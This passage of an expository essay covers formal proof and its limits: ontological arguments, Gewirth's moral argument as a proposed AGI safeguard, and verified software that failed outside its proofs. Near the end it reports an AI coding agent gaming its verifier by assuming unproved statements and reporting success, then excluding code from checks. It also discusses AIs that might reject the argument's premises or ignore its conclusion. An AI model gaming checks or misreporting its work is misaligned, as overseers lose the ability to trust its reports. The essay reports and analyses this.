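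But some good arguments also beg the question under this criterion. Suppose a train's warning light comes on, which means that the brakes or the speed sensor is faulty. A test then shows that the sensor works, so the engineer concludes that the brakes are faulty. Given that the sensor works, "the brakes or the sensor is faulty" is equivalent to "the brakes are faulty", so the first premise strictly begs the question. Rushby accepts this result for arguments of this form, because anyone who has accepted the other premise can't believe either statement without believing the other. However, the warning light gave the engineer a reason to believe the first premise before the sensor test, and that reason didn't depend on any opinion about the brakes.

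An equivalence therefore shows readers which premise to examine, and they can then ask what reason there is to believe it. For Premise 2, Anselm's reason was that existing in reality is greater than existing only in the mind. Rushby allows that the original wording is somewhat persuasive because it suggests why someone might believe the premise. A reader who finds this reason weak is left with a premise that nobody would accept unless they already accepted the conclusion.

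Oppenheimer and Zalta (2022) replied to critics of their version in *On Anselm's Ontological Argument in Proslogion II*. They objected, among other things, that whole arguments beg the question, not single premises. Rushby answers that philosophers have long directed the charge at particular premises, but he concedes that his criteria flag too many. For instance, without trichotomy, P1 strictly begs the question, although its only role is to introduce the being that the argument is about. He uses the criteria to find premises that may beg the question and leaves people to judge whether they do.

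### Gaunilo's island

Rushby regards another defect as more serious than circularity. "Some being is greater than x" means the same as "x is not a greatest being". Premise 2 is therefore equivalent to the statement that a being that does not really exist is not a greatest being, or in other words that every greatest being really exists. With this wording the argument becomes:

1. There is a greatest being.
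2. Every greatest being really exists.
3. So there is a greatest being that really exists.

PVS can prove this without using the definition of "greatest", so the proof would work with any other term. Replacing "greatest being" with "most perfect island" gives Gaunilo's parody. Rushby calls an argument vacuous if it never uses the meaning of its central term. He found a vacuous variant of each version that uses the phrase "something than which there is no greater". Oppenheimer and Zalta's version has no vacuous variant, because it needs the definition to prove that there is only one greatest being.

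He also describes how to build the published versions from a vacuous one by choosing a definition of "greatest", substituting it into the second premise, and rearranging the result until the original wording is hard to recognise. In his view, nobody who has seen this can trust the premise.

The island argument may still be weaker than Anselm's. A valid argument stays valid when its terms change, as the toaster argument did when "toaster" became "spaniel", but the new premises must also be true. Rushby had rejected Gaunilo's parody in 2013, arguing that P1 is false of islands because one can always add another palm tree.

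The vacuous variant shows that the definition of God contributes nothing to the logic. The definition can still give a reason to believe the premises, but the palm-tree reply makes it harder to use that way. If there is no greatest island because any island could be improved, a defender has to explain why the same isn't true of beings. Rushby sympathises with people who reject P1, which he thinks comes very close to assuming the conclusion.

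### From a theorem to a claim about the world

Rushby's three questions for a regulator apply to Anselm's theorem as much as to a safety proof. Suppose engineers have proved that a train's controller commands full braking whenever the measured speed exceeds the limit.

A proved theorem may not establish what we want it to. The engineers' theorem is about a command, but passengers care whether the train slows down. Similarly, Anselm's theorem is about the greatest being, and a believer has to add that this being is God.

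The braking proof may assume that the measured speed is always within 1 km/h of the true speed, and engineers can test on a track whether this axiom is true of the real world. Nobody can test P1 or "reality trumps", so each reader has to decide whether those axioms seem true.

A formal text may not represent the informal argument. The engineers may have been relying on the driver to notice a broken sensor, which the formal version leaves out. In Anselm's case, Rushby thinks that Premise 2, which makes the argument circular, is arguably closer to the original than his own axioms, which avoid the circularity.

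He also warns that the ontological argument is in one respect a poor model for safety cases, because "its very purpose is to compel belief in one interpretation". The number model weakens the ontological argument, since someone could accept the axioms and the theorem but take them to be about zero. A safety proof can have unintended interpretations and be just as valuable. If the axioms of the braking proof are also true of a toy train, so is the theorem. Passengers only need the axioms to be true of their own train and the theorem to describe something that matters to them.

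The warning is right because engineers can point to the train, measure it, and compare it with the axioms, but nobody can point to the greatest being, so we have only the argument's words to tell us what it is about. The logic is the same in both cases: if Rushby's axioms are true of beings and "really exists" has its ordinary meaning, then the greatest being really exists, even though the same axioms are also true of numbers.

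In a footnote, Rushby adds that a safety case may need to compel an interpretation of one word after all, "safety". Each theorem in the case covers one property, such as when the brakes come on or when the doors can open. It is fairly easy to see that each property contributes to safety, but difficult to be sure that the verified properties together give a complete account of it.

The engineers might count a train as safe if its brakes and doors behave as the theorems require. A train could meet both conditions and still catch fire, just as zero meets every condition on the greatest being. Measuring the brakes and doors more carefully would not reveal the omission, and neither would PVS, because none of the theorems covers fire. Somebody has to think of fire and add it to the list of conditions.

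## Gewirth's moral argument as a proposed guarantee for advanced AI

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to prove a moral principle by reasoning alone, much as Anselm had tried to prove God's existence. He argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being, or else contradict themselves. His principle of generic consistency requires us to respect these rights in the people our actions affect as well as in ourselves.

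If Gewirth's argument is correct, it applies to any AI system that acts for purposes and can reason. In *Bounding the impact of AGI* (2014), the mathematical linguist András Kornai proposed using the argument as a safety guarantee. David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller checked a version of it in Isabelle in 2018.

### From acting to having rights

Each agent has to go through the argument in the first person. These are the main steps, simplified from a summary by Deryck Beyleveld, Gewirth's best-known defender:

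1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. That purpose is good by my own standards.
3. I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere with them.
6. So every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

Under step 2, acting for a purpose commits me to valuing that purpose, whether or not it really is good. A burglar who breaks into a house, for example, is committed to valuing getting in. The later steps are also about what acting commits me to.

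Gewirth defends step 5 indirectly. If I deny that others ought to leave my freedom and well-being alone, then I accept that others may take these away. But by step 4 I hold that I must have them, and Gewirth thinks nobody can consistently hold both views.

Step 6 depends on why I have the right. If the reason were something special about me, such as my intelligence, I would have to accept that I would lose the right without it. But even then I would still be an agent, so by steps 1 to 5 I would still have to claim the right. So the reason can only be that I am an agent, which is equally true of every other agent.

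### Does needing something give me a right to it?

Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that needing something is different from having a right to it. A chess player needs to protect the king to stay in the game, but doesn't think the opponent is wrong to attack it. In the same way, I can be determined to keep my freedom and still believe that nobody has a duty to let me keep it.

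A defender of Gewirth's argument can reply that I can give up chess and still pursue other goals, but I can't pursue any goal without agency. This explains why I would resist interference with my agency so fiercely, but not why other people ought to refrain from it.

Another objection is that I must claim a right for myself but need not accept anyone else's. Gewirth's reply is the reasoning behind step 6. It works if step 5 has established a genuine right, because all agents share the reason for that right. But if step 5 has shown only that I must demand to be left alone, step 6 shows only that every agent must demand this, which I can accept without owing the others anything. Both objections therefore depend on step 5.

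Kornai also quotes E. J. Bond's complaint that Gewirth turns wickedness into "a kind of intellectual incompetence". Kornai welcomes this because, if it is true, more competent AIs will restrain less competent ones from doing wrong. Kornai also quotes Kai Nielsen, who thought that the thesis "just has to be wrong" and that the task was to find the mistake. Nielsen's view is a reason for suspicion, but refuting the argument requires finding the faulty step. Beyleveld answered many critics in a 1991 book, but his *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* (2012) still reports "widespread scepticism" in its abstract.

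### Kornai's proposal

Kornai wants a guarantee that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to be at least as autonomous and rational as people, will not wipe out humanity. He argues that Gewirth's argument would compel such systems to behave morally, "provided Gewirth's argument can be formally shown to be conclusive". He wants ethical principles to bind machines as mathematics does. No machine, however intelligent, can square the circle with ruler and compass, and we can be sure of this without knowing anything about the machine's goals.

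Kornai also calculates how reliable the guarantee must be. Natural causes produce a mass extinction about once in 10⁸ years, and he wants AI to add less risk than that. He assumes a processor performs at most 10⁵⁶ logical operations a year, so it may make no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ operations. He bases the 10⁵⁶ on the Planck time, the shortest time he thinks an operation could take, but one operation per Planck time comes to about 10⁵¹ a year. His limit is therefore stricter than it needs to be, but even the corrected limit is far out of reach for a physical safety device, since the best measurements in physics are accurate to only about 12 digits. He concludes that only mathematics could provide the guarantee.

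Mathematicians also make mistakes, and Kornai cites three errors in at most three million mathematics and physics papers, a rate of at least one per million. He therefore prefers short proofs that many people can check. Gewirth's argument fills 380 pages and Beyleveld's skeleton version about 60, so Kornai called for a formal proof.

One of these rates measures errors per paper and the other errors per operation. More importantly, even if Gewirth's argument contained no errors, a machine could still act against it far more often than once in 10⁶⁴ operations.

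### The premises that Isabelle needed

In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018), Fuenmayor and Benzmüller took up Kornai's call. They used the same translation method as for Gödel's argument, but they needed a logic of obligation, and the simplest one can become contradictory when somebody violates a rule. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) gives an example from data protection. Personal data must be processed lawfully. Data processed lawfully must be kept, and data processed unlawfully must be erased. When the researchers added the fact that some data had been processed unlawfully, the rules became contradictory in the simple logic, which let the provers derive an obligation to kill someone called Mary.

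Logics with conditional obligations can avoid this, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller chose one by José Carmo and Andrew Jones. To handle the word "I", they added ideas from the philosopher David Kaplan. "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, although the speaker could have been somewhere else. Kaplan counts such a sentence as valid because it is true in every context. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call these sentences a priori and use the notion to express what an agent must accept from its own standpoint.

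Gewirth's stated premises were not enough to prove the conclusion. The table lists the axioms of the Isabelle version.

| Axiom | In words | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Anyone who is an agent is an agent in every context | Added |
| Goodness 1 | If someone acts for a purpose, it is good for them | Gewirth |
| Goodness 2 | If a purpose is good for someone, so is whatever they need for it | Gewirth |
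| Goodness 3 | Any possible state of affairs ought to be so, on condition that it is a priori good for someone | Added |
| Need | Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose | Gewirth |
| Contingency | Everyone could have freedom and well-being, and could lack them | Made explicit |
| Ought | If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible | Added, but close to a passage in Gewirth |
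| Interference | Somebody interferes with a state of affairs exactly when it is not possible | Added |

The last axiom is odd, because it implies that if a drought makes a farmer's well-being impossible, somebody must be interfering with it.

These axioms are consistent, because Nitpick found a model of them with one individual, one context and two worlds. The 2018 proof concluded that each agent, from its own standpoint, has a right to freedom and well-being. In April 2019 Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added a proof that, from every agent's standpoint, every agent has this right.

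Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, present their formalisation of Gewirth's argument as a demonstration of a method, not a defence of Gewirth. They describe the issues they fixed in the argument as minor and their work as a first step towards assessing Kornai's claim. Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, treat the formalisation as already achieved, though they admit that much of their own programme is still a plan.

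The proof relies on Goodness 3 to make the disputed step 5. In the formal version, "good" always means good for some agent, but "ought" is not relative to any agent. The axiom therefore allows an inference from what is good for one agent to what ought to be so for everyone, which MacIntyre rejected. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call the axiom the weakest premise they could find that makes the proof work. The formalisation is useful here because it states the disputed step as an explicit axiom that critics can accept or reject.

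### What else these axioms imply

Sobel's test of asking what else the axioms imply exposes a trivialising consequence here too:

1. In Carmo and Jones's logic, a conditional obligation can exist only if its condition and the thing it requires could both be true together. Goodness 3 asserts such an obligation for every possible state of affairs, so its condition must be true in at least one world.
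2. The condition is that the state of affairs is a priori good for a given individual. Whether something is a priori good doesn't vary from world to world, so the condition is true in all of them. Every possible state of affairs is therefore good for everybody.
3. Since the condition is always met, anything that could be either true or false ought to be true. The same applies to its negation.

Anything that could have been otherwise therefore ought both to be as it is and to be otherwise. For example, Alice ought both to have and to lack freedom and well-being. Bob even has a right that nobody interfere with Alice's lacking them, because "being such that Alice lacks freedom and well-being" counts as a property of Bob, like the odd properties in Sobel's derivation.

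The consistency check could not have revealed this, because the logic allows conflicting obligations. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller checked that their logic doesn't make every truth obligatory, but did so before adding the axioms about goodness.

The proof printed in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* depends on the flaw. It first assumes that I act for a purpose and derives that the purpose is good for me, but it uses neither statement to derive the right. It instead uses Goodness 3 to show that something is good for me. The axioms therefore imply that every individual, agent or not, has the right, whereas Gewirth's central idea was to derive rights from agency.

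A small change to Goodness 3 avoids the problem. The new version is that if something could be either true or false and is a priori good for someone, then it ought to be true. This no longer implies that anything is good, so the three steps above fail. The right to freedom and well-being still follows, and the proof now needs the premise that I act for a purpose. MacIntyre's objection applies equally to both versions.

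### Rejecting a premise

Even if a repaired proof passes the checker, an AI system could deny one of its premises. Kornai thinks step 1 is the most likely source of any trouble in applying the argument to AI. A loose coalition of AI systems might deny that there is a single "I" to which the argument applies, and a superintelligent system might have good reasons to reject ordinary assumptions about actions and purposes.

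In a later talk, *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, Kornai (2025) holds that the principle binds an AI once the AI declares that it can reason and set its own goals. He adds that developers generally train current language models not to admit that they can set their own goals. If so, training can determine whether a model accepts the first premise, and a model that denies this premise has not contradicted itself.

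An AI might also accept that all agents have rights but deny that humans are agents. Kornai takes this possibility seriously because people have often denied their opponents' rights by declaring them subhuman. He suggests building deep into AI systems the ability to recognise agents, or proving that every agent ought to have this ability, but he has no such proof. In the Isabelle version, the agency axiom ensures that anyone who is an agent from their own standpoint is also an agent from everyone else's. This settles who counts as an agent in the formal theory, but it doesn't give a machine a way to recognise one.

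### Accepting the conclusion without acting on it

An agent can also accept every premise, follow the proof, and then ignore its conclusion. Kornai compares this to the thought "I know I shouldn't, but", which he says we face "at every slice of cheesecake". He also quotes Robert Nozick's remark that someone who doesn't mind being called irrational "can skip away happily".

The comparison with squaring the circle fails here because a machine can't square the circle whatever it believes, but it can hurt people while contradicting itself. The formal theorem even implies that this is possible, because it uses a kind of obligation that, by definition, covers only what could fail to happen. If it is obligatory that nobody interfere with Alice's freedom and well-being, there is a possible world in which somebody does.

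According to *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. Kornai believes that Gewirth's argument, if free of errors, would defeat this thesis for AIs that can understand the argument. But this would happen only if understanding the argument also changed what they pursued.

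Kornai's answer relies on competition between AIs. He hopes to prove that any system of logic more powerful than one containing Gewirth's argument must contain the argument too. AIs that respect Gewirth's principle would then have an evolutionary advantage and could restrain the others. He concedes that without such a theorem, the project only concerns AIs that voluntarily submit to ethical reasoning. Even with the theorem, we would know only that the most powerful reasoners can prove the principle, and they might still not act on it.

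By 2023, Kornai and colleagues were treating this as an open problem and had named it after David Hume, who wrote that reason is the slave of the passions. They imagine an AI that combines a theorem prover with components that learn by optimisation, so its designers must decide which part can overrule the other. They propose testing different designs in a sandbox where the system can only prove theorems. Their long-term goal is a system that finds Gewirth's principle so compelling that it cannot depart from it. To show that they had built one, they would need evidence that its conclusions control its actions, which a proof of the principle does not provide.

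## Verified software that failed outside its proof

Nobody has built an AI system around Gewirth's principle, so nobody can test whether such a system would follow it. But engineers have proved many ordinary programs correct, and researchers have then searched those programs for faults. They found very few errors in the parts the proofs covered. Most of the faults were in unverified code around those parts, in an incomplete specification, or in a false assumption about the network, hardware or arithmetic.

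### The CompCert compiler

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. A faulty compiler can introduce errors into a correct program, so a proof about the original code may not hold for the compiled instructions. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. If one result differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably at fault. Over three years they reported more than 325 new bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two major open-source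 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert had six bugs that made it silently mistranslate programs. All were in its front end, which handles the first steps of translation and was not yet covered by the proof. One test program checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a number that could only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but CompCert's translation gave "false".

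Two more bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. The model left out the 16-bit limit on a number in one kind of instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction containing a number that didn't fit. The assembler, the program that handles the next step, rejected such instructions, as the developers had expected.

A compiler's middle end rearranges a program to make it faster. Yang and colleagues found many bugs in the other compilers' middle ends but none in CompCert's, which its developers had verified. By early 2011 the developers had extended the proof to more of the front end, partly in response to the bug reports. Csmith could no longer find any mistranslation in the development version, despite about six years of processor time.

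This is strong evidence that the proof worked, because Csmith was designed mainly to find middle-end bugs and had found them in every other compiler. It is weaker evidence about features that Csmith's programs never used, such as floating-point numbers, strings and recursion.

### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers so that the service continues if one fails. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found by examining three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The researchers read the code and specifications, ran the systems while a testing tool duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious errors, and checked whether bugs from one system, or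 from unverified systems, occurred in the others.

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the proved part to the operating system | 11 | Verdi's server crashed if a client's request arrived in two pieces |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

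Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could make a server crash or hang. Five of the 11 involved communication, three involved saving data to disk, and three involved limits on memory or message size. Chapar, for example, used an algorithm designed for a reliable network, but its servers used a communication method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could undo a later update, so a user might see a reply but not the request it answered. Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes. They were right about the theorem, but the system they built did not meet that assumption.

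In one of the 11 cases, the crash happened in code that Verdi's tools had generated from the proved program. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the code that listed the missing requests ran out of memory. The proof did not cover how much memory the program would need.

The specification bugs did not affect how the servers ran, but they weakened the proofs' guarantees. IronFleet's servers discarded duplicate requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. They counted this as a bug because most applications expect each request to take effect exactly once. IronFleet's developers agreed about what the proof established but did not consider this a bug, because they understood the property they had set out to prove as not including exactly-once execution.

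The other specification bug was in an example program for Chapar. A check ran only if a certain condition was true and tested only that condition, so it could never fail.

IronFleet's build tool read the verifier's error count but stopped before the message that the prover had crashed. A crashed prover finds no errors, so the tool reported success. The copy of the prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because some of its files were incompatible. Any program would then pass, even one containing a false assertion. None of the serious tool bugs was in the part that reasons about proofs. Other researchers used Csmith to test Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, and *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* mentions fifty bugs found this way.

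Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and specifically looked for errors in the protocols, the rules that keep the computers in agreement. They found none, although these protocols are notoriously hard to implement. They also sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are much larger, have far more users and do many things that the verified prototypes don't. Comparing protocol bugs is fairer, because both groups of systems implement these protocols.

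They attribute the difference to redundancy. A single programming mistake can cause a failure in unverified code, but in verified code a mistake survives only if an error in the specification or the verifier happens to hide it. The connecting code and the assumptions have no such protection.

These parts are small, typically a few hundred lines, so testing them thoroughly is practical. The researchers built a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Some of the tests deliberately break the program and check that verification fails. If a broken program still passes verification, the specification is probably incomplete.

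### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a laptop joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it and the router exchange four messages, called a handshake, to agree on a secret key. In 2005 John Mitchell and four colleagues published a proof that this key stays secret even if an attacker can alter and replay the messages. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) describes their proof as apparently correct. Other researchers had proved that the encryption itself is secure as long as the sender never uses the same number, called a nonce, twice with the same key. The sender normally chooses nonces by counting up from zero.

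In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could nevertheless decrypt Wi-Fi traffic. Radio messages sometimes get lost, so the router resends a handshake message if it gets no answer. A laptop that had already received the message would reinstall the same key and restart its count from zero, so it would reuse numbers with that key. An attacker could cause this.

Vanhoef (2017) noted in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that researchers had proved two things: the handshake kept the key secret, and the encryption was secure. He also noted that in over a decade nobody had found an attack other than guessing the password. The key reinstallation attack contradicted neither theorem, because the encryption proof relied on a premise about how the laptop numbers its messages, and the handshake proof did not establish it. Checking each proof by machine would not have exposed this gap.

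The first repairs relied on informal reasoning. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed one, and the IEEE, which maintains the standard, adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found new attacks that bypassed both.

In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) then built the first formal model detailed enough to show the attacks. It included repeated messages, key renewal and a power-saving mode that had seemed irrelevant to security. They also dropped the usual assumption that encryption is perfect and let the attacker exploit repeated nonces, which are numbers meant to be used only once. Without repairs, the model reproduced the attacks, which was evidence that it included the behaviour that mattered. With a later set of repairs in place, they used an automated prover to show that the keys stay secret. The proof covers the design of WPA2,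 so a particular router or laptop can still contain programming errors.

### The assumptions behind seL4

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the central program that controls access to a computer's memory and devices. (It has nothing to do with the kernel of a proof assistant.) Its developers proved in Isabelle that its C code meets its specification and has certain security properties. For some processors, automatic tools extend the proof to the compiled instructions, so users of those processors don't have to trust the compiler.

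The developers also publish a list of what they have not proved. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the main assumptions are:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts.
- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for ARM processors are correct, including the code that manages the processor's memory caches.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
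- The developers have found all the conditions under which the kernel's own access to memory behaves normally. The proof assistant checks the conditions they listed, but not whether the list is complete.
- No other device writes directly to memory, or any device that does so behaves properly.
- The hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak. Only the proof of confidentiality needs this assumption.

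The developers acknowledge that the last assumption is false. A program can sometimes learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes, and the model does not include timing. They therefore claim only that secrets do not leak through the channels in the model. This narrower claim is less reassuring, but the false assumption doesn't undermine it.

The seL4 proof assumes that devices won't overwrite the kernel. Many disk and network devices can write directly to memory, and a faulty driver could make one of them overwrite it. Engineers who build a product with seL4 therefore have to verify those drivers or keep such devices out.

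Two further assumptions are that the axioms of higher-order logic are consistent and that the prover checked this proof correctly. The developers think both are very likely true, and that anyone worried about the proof should worry about the other assumptions first. Publishing the assumptions gives reviewers a short list to examine instead of many thousands of lines of code, though the list can still be incomplete, as the list of Scott's axioms was without comprehension.

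### Exact numbers and rounded ones

A neural network's output comes from a huge number of additions and multiplications. Computers usually store these numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits, so each step may introduce a small rounding error.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. It rounds 100.4 to 100 after each addition, so it gets 100 instead of the exact total, 100.8. If the network labels a picture "stop sign" whenever the total exceeds 100.5, one could prove using exact arithmetic that it gives this label, but the real network would not. Adding the two small numbers first would give 101, so even the order of the additions can matter.

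Verifiers for neural networks often try to prove robustness, meaning that no sufficiently small change to an input, such as slightly brighter pixels, will change the network's answer. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) pointed out that many verifiers modelled floating-point arithmetic inaccurately. For a network that somebody else had already trained, they efficiently found inputs that disproved the robustness results of a "complete" verifier, one that is supposed to settle every robustness question correctly. They also designed networks that made another verifier give wrong results.

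Even tiny rounding errors matter because an attacker can search for the borderline cases they affect, however rare, as Jia and Rinard did. They conclude that a verifier has to model rounding accurately or allow a safe margin for it, both in the network's calculations and in its own. The theorem then applies to the arithmetic that the deployed network performs.

### Programs that AI agents wrote and proved

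Until recently, few projects could spare the labor for proofs like seL4's, which took roughly twenty person-years. AI agents have made such proofs much less work. Ten agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt in April 2026 to break lean-zip, a program verified in Lean. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had Anthropic's Claude attack it. Claude ran the program about 106 million times on generated inputs and found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

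It did find two other bugs. One was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which had no theorems about it. A 156-byte file with a hugely overstated data size could make it crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. When a program requests memory for an array of bytes, the runtime adds 24 to the requested size. For a request of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes, and the program may write far more than that. This bug had been present in every version of Lean 4.

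*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a much larger project. Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, and it found bugs that people had missed for years. To avoid writing specifications by hand, they used short test programs that the libraries' developers had already written. These programs normally run a library on random data to see whether it crashes. Claude instead had to prove that each test program would not crash on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, and the Rocq kernel checked the proofs.

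Such a theorem covers every input to the test program, but usually only one way of using the library. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026) illustrates this with a small library for reading data. The test program opens a data source, reads from it once and closes it, and this never causes an error. But if the source contains 64 bytes and a program reads 40 bytes twice, the second read runs from byte 40 to byte 80, 16 bytes past the end. Reading in several steps is a normal use of the library, so the library is faulty even though the proof is correct.

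Lim and colleagues propose test programs that can make any sequence of permitted calls to a library. The programs must exclude forbidden calls, such as reading from a source after closing it, because a crash after one would be the caller's fault. A proof about such a program would cover everyone who uses the library properly, but it would be harder to find because it must account for sequences of any length. Lim and colleagues have published such programs for 29 libraries as a challenge to others.

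When AI agents write both the program and its specification, the same misunderstanding may affect both. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had agents write security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. The verifier, GNATprove, proved 49,280 statements about the code. For most components, these proofs ruled out errors such as overflows and reading outside an array, but did not establish that the component computed the right result.

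One component implemented SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The agent put two of the inputs to the encryption keys in the wrong order, but every proof succeeded because none of the proved statements specified the order. The error appeared when the program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, and the first encrypted message failed. Two copies of the agent's program would have derived the same wrong keys and communicated without error. In another component, standard test data showed that an encoding step was correct for the smallest security setting but wrong for larger ones.

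Philipp estimates that the agents reduced the human work by a factor of 20 to 40, though this rests on a single comparison. The human supervisor wrote no code or proofs but had to watch for cheating. Early on, an agent that could not prove some statements told GNATprove to assume them, in effect adding them as axioms, and reported success. Philipp prohibited this, and the agent later began excluding parts of the code from verification instead. An automatic ban on exclusions would not have worked, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to be excluded. Philipp therefore relies on written instructions to the agent and on a person reviewing what it leaves out.

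## AI-written mathematics: misstated theorems and faulty checkers

AI systems also write proofs in pure mathematics. Most Lean proofs rest on the same three axioms, which few mathematicians would question. The two main remaining risks are misformalised statements and faulty checkers, and examples of both came to light in 2026.

### How formal statements go wrong

Google DeepMind maintains a public collection of mathematical problems stated in Lean, which people and AI systems can try to prove or disprove. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes the collection and its mistakes. The collection contains 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open conjectures and 2,923 solved problems. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalisations.

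The paper sorts these errors into three levels. In a translation error, the source is accurate and explicit, but the Lean version does not match it. In an underspecified problem, the source leaves out something that experts would understand. In a source error, the informal text is not what its author meant.

| Level | Type | Number fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 (3%) | A misplaced bracket changed what a formula meant |
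| Translation | Semantic | 103 (35%) | A definition of "all coefficients are odd" that no polynomial could meet |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 (48%) | The Lean version left out a condition, which made the statement false |
| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | 23 (8%) | The source asked about every N but meant every sufficiently large N |
| Source | Reporting | 15 (5%) | A later paper repeated a problem without the words "at most" |
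| Source | Mathematical | 1 (0.3%) | The published problem was clearly not the one Erdős intended |

Semantic errors arise because Lean's conventions differ from mathematicians' habits. The definition in the table was meant to cover polynomials such as 3x² + x + 5, and it required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. But in Lean, this polynomial has a coefficient of 0 for x³ and every higher power, and 0 is even, so the definition excludes it. The corrected definition requires odd coefficients only up to the highest power that occurs in the polynomial.

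Translation errors make up 87% of the total. A Lean expert can often find them by comparing the formal statement with its source, but finding source errors usually requires someone who knows the mathematics. The percentages cover only errors that somebody noticed, so they probably understate the share of errors that are hard to notice.

*A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes a semantic error in a project on the prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes lie below a given number. The AI assistant GitHub Copilot translated one of the project's smaller results, an inequality containing the term n^(3/2), into Lean. When Lean divides one whole number by another, it drops the remainder, so 3/2 is 1. The term therefore became n^1, which for n = 100 is 100 instead of 1,000.

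Lean accepted the statement because it was well formed. The mathematician Terence Tao had reviewed it and later took the blame for not reading it carefully enough, since it had "looked" right. AlphaProof, an AI prover from Google DeepMind, proved the statement very quickly. After another contributor pointed out the division, Tao approved a change that corrected the statement and removed the old proof, and he opened a request for a new one.

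Tao thinks a person writing the proof might have noticed that it was suspiciously easy. Someone would probably have found the error eventually, because the larger proof needed the intended inequality. A project's final theorem has no such protection, because no later step depends on it.

### When a proof reveals a bad statement

AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove the statements in Google DeepMind's collection of formalised conjectures. *Formal Conjectures* reports that AlphaProof's successes mainly reveal misformalisations. This makes sense, because an error in formalising a hard problem often makes it trivially true or false.

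Suppose 50 of 1,000 open conjectures are misstated, and a prover can settle half of the misstated ones but only 1% of the others. It will settle 25 misstated conjectures and about 10 correctly stated ones, so about 70% of its results will be for misstated conjectures. If it could settle 10% of the correctly stated conjectures, those results would outnumber the results for misstated ones by almost four to one.

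Provers are improving quickly. Of the 100 open conjectures that the project set aside as a fixed test, 17 now count as solved, though three of those turned out to have earlier solutions. The project still has people check whether each new result answers the intended question.

The same problem affects proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind system called Aletheia attempted 700 problems that were posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open on a website. Its verifier narrowed the answers to 212, and mathematicians could grade 200 of them. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the correct ones addressed the problem Erdős intended.

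The other 50 were valid answers to different questions, and many of those questions were trivial. Most of the misreadings happened because Aletheia lacked the website's definitions and used another legitimate meaning of a technical term. A proof checker would have rejected the 137 flawed answers, but it would have accepted the other 50 if the formal statements had contained the same misreadings.

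### Two Erdős problems

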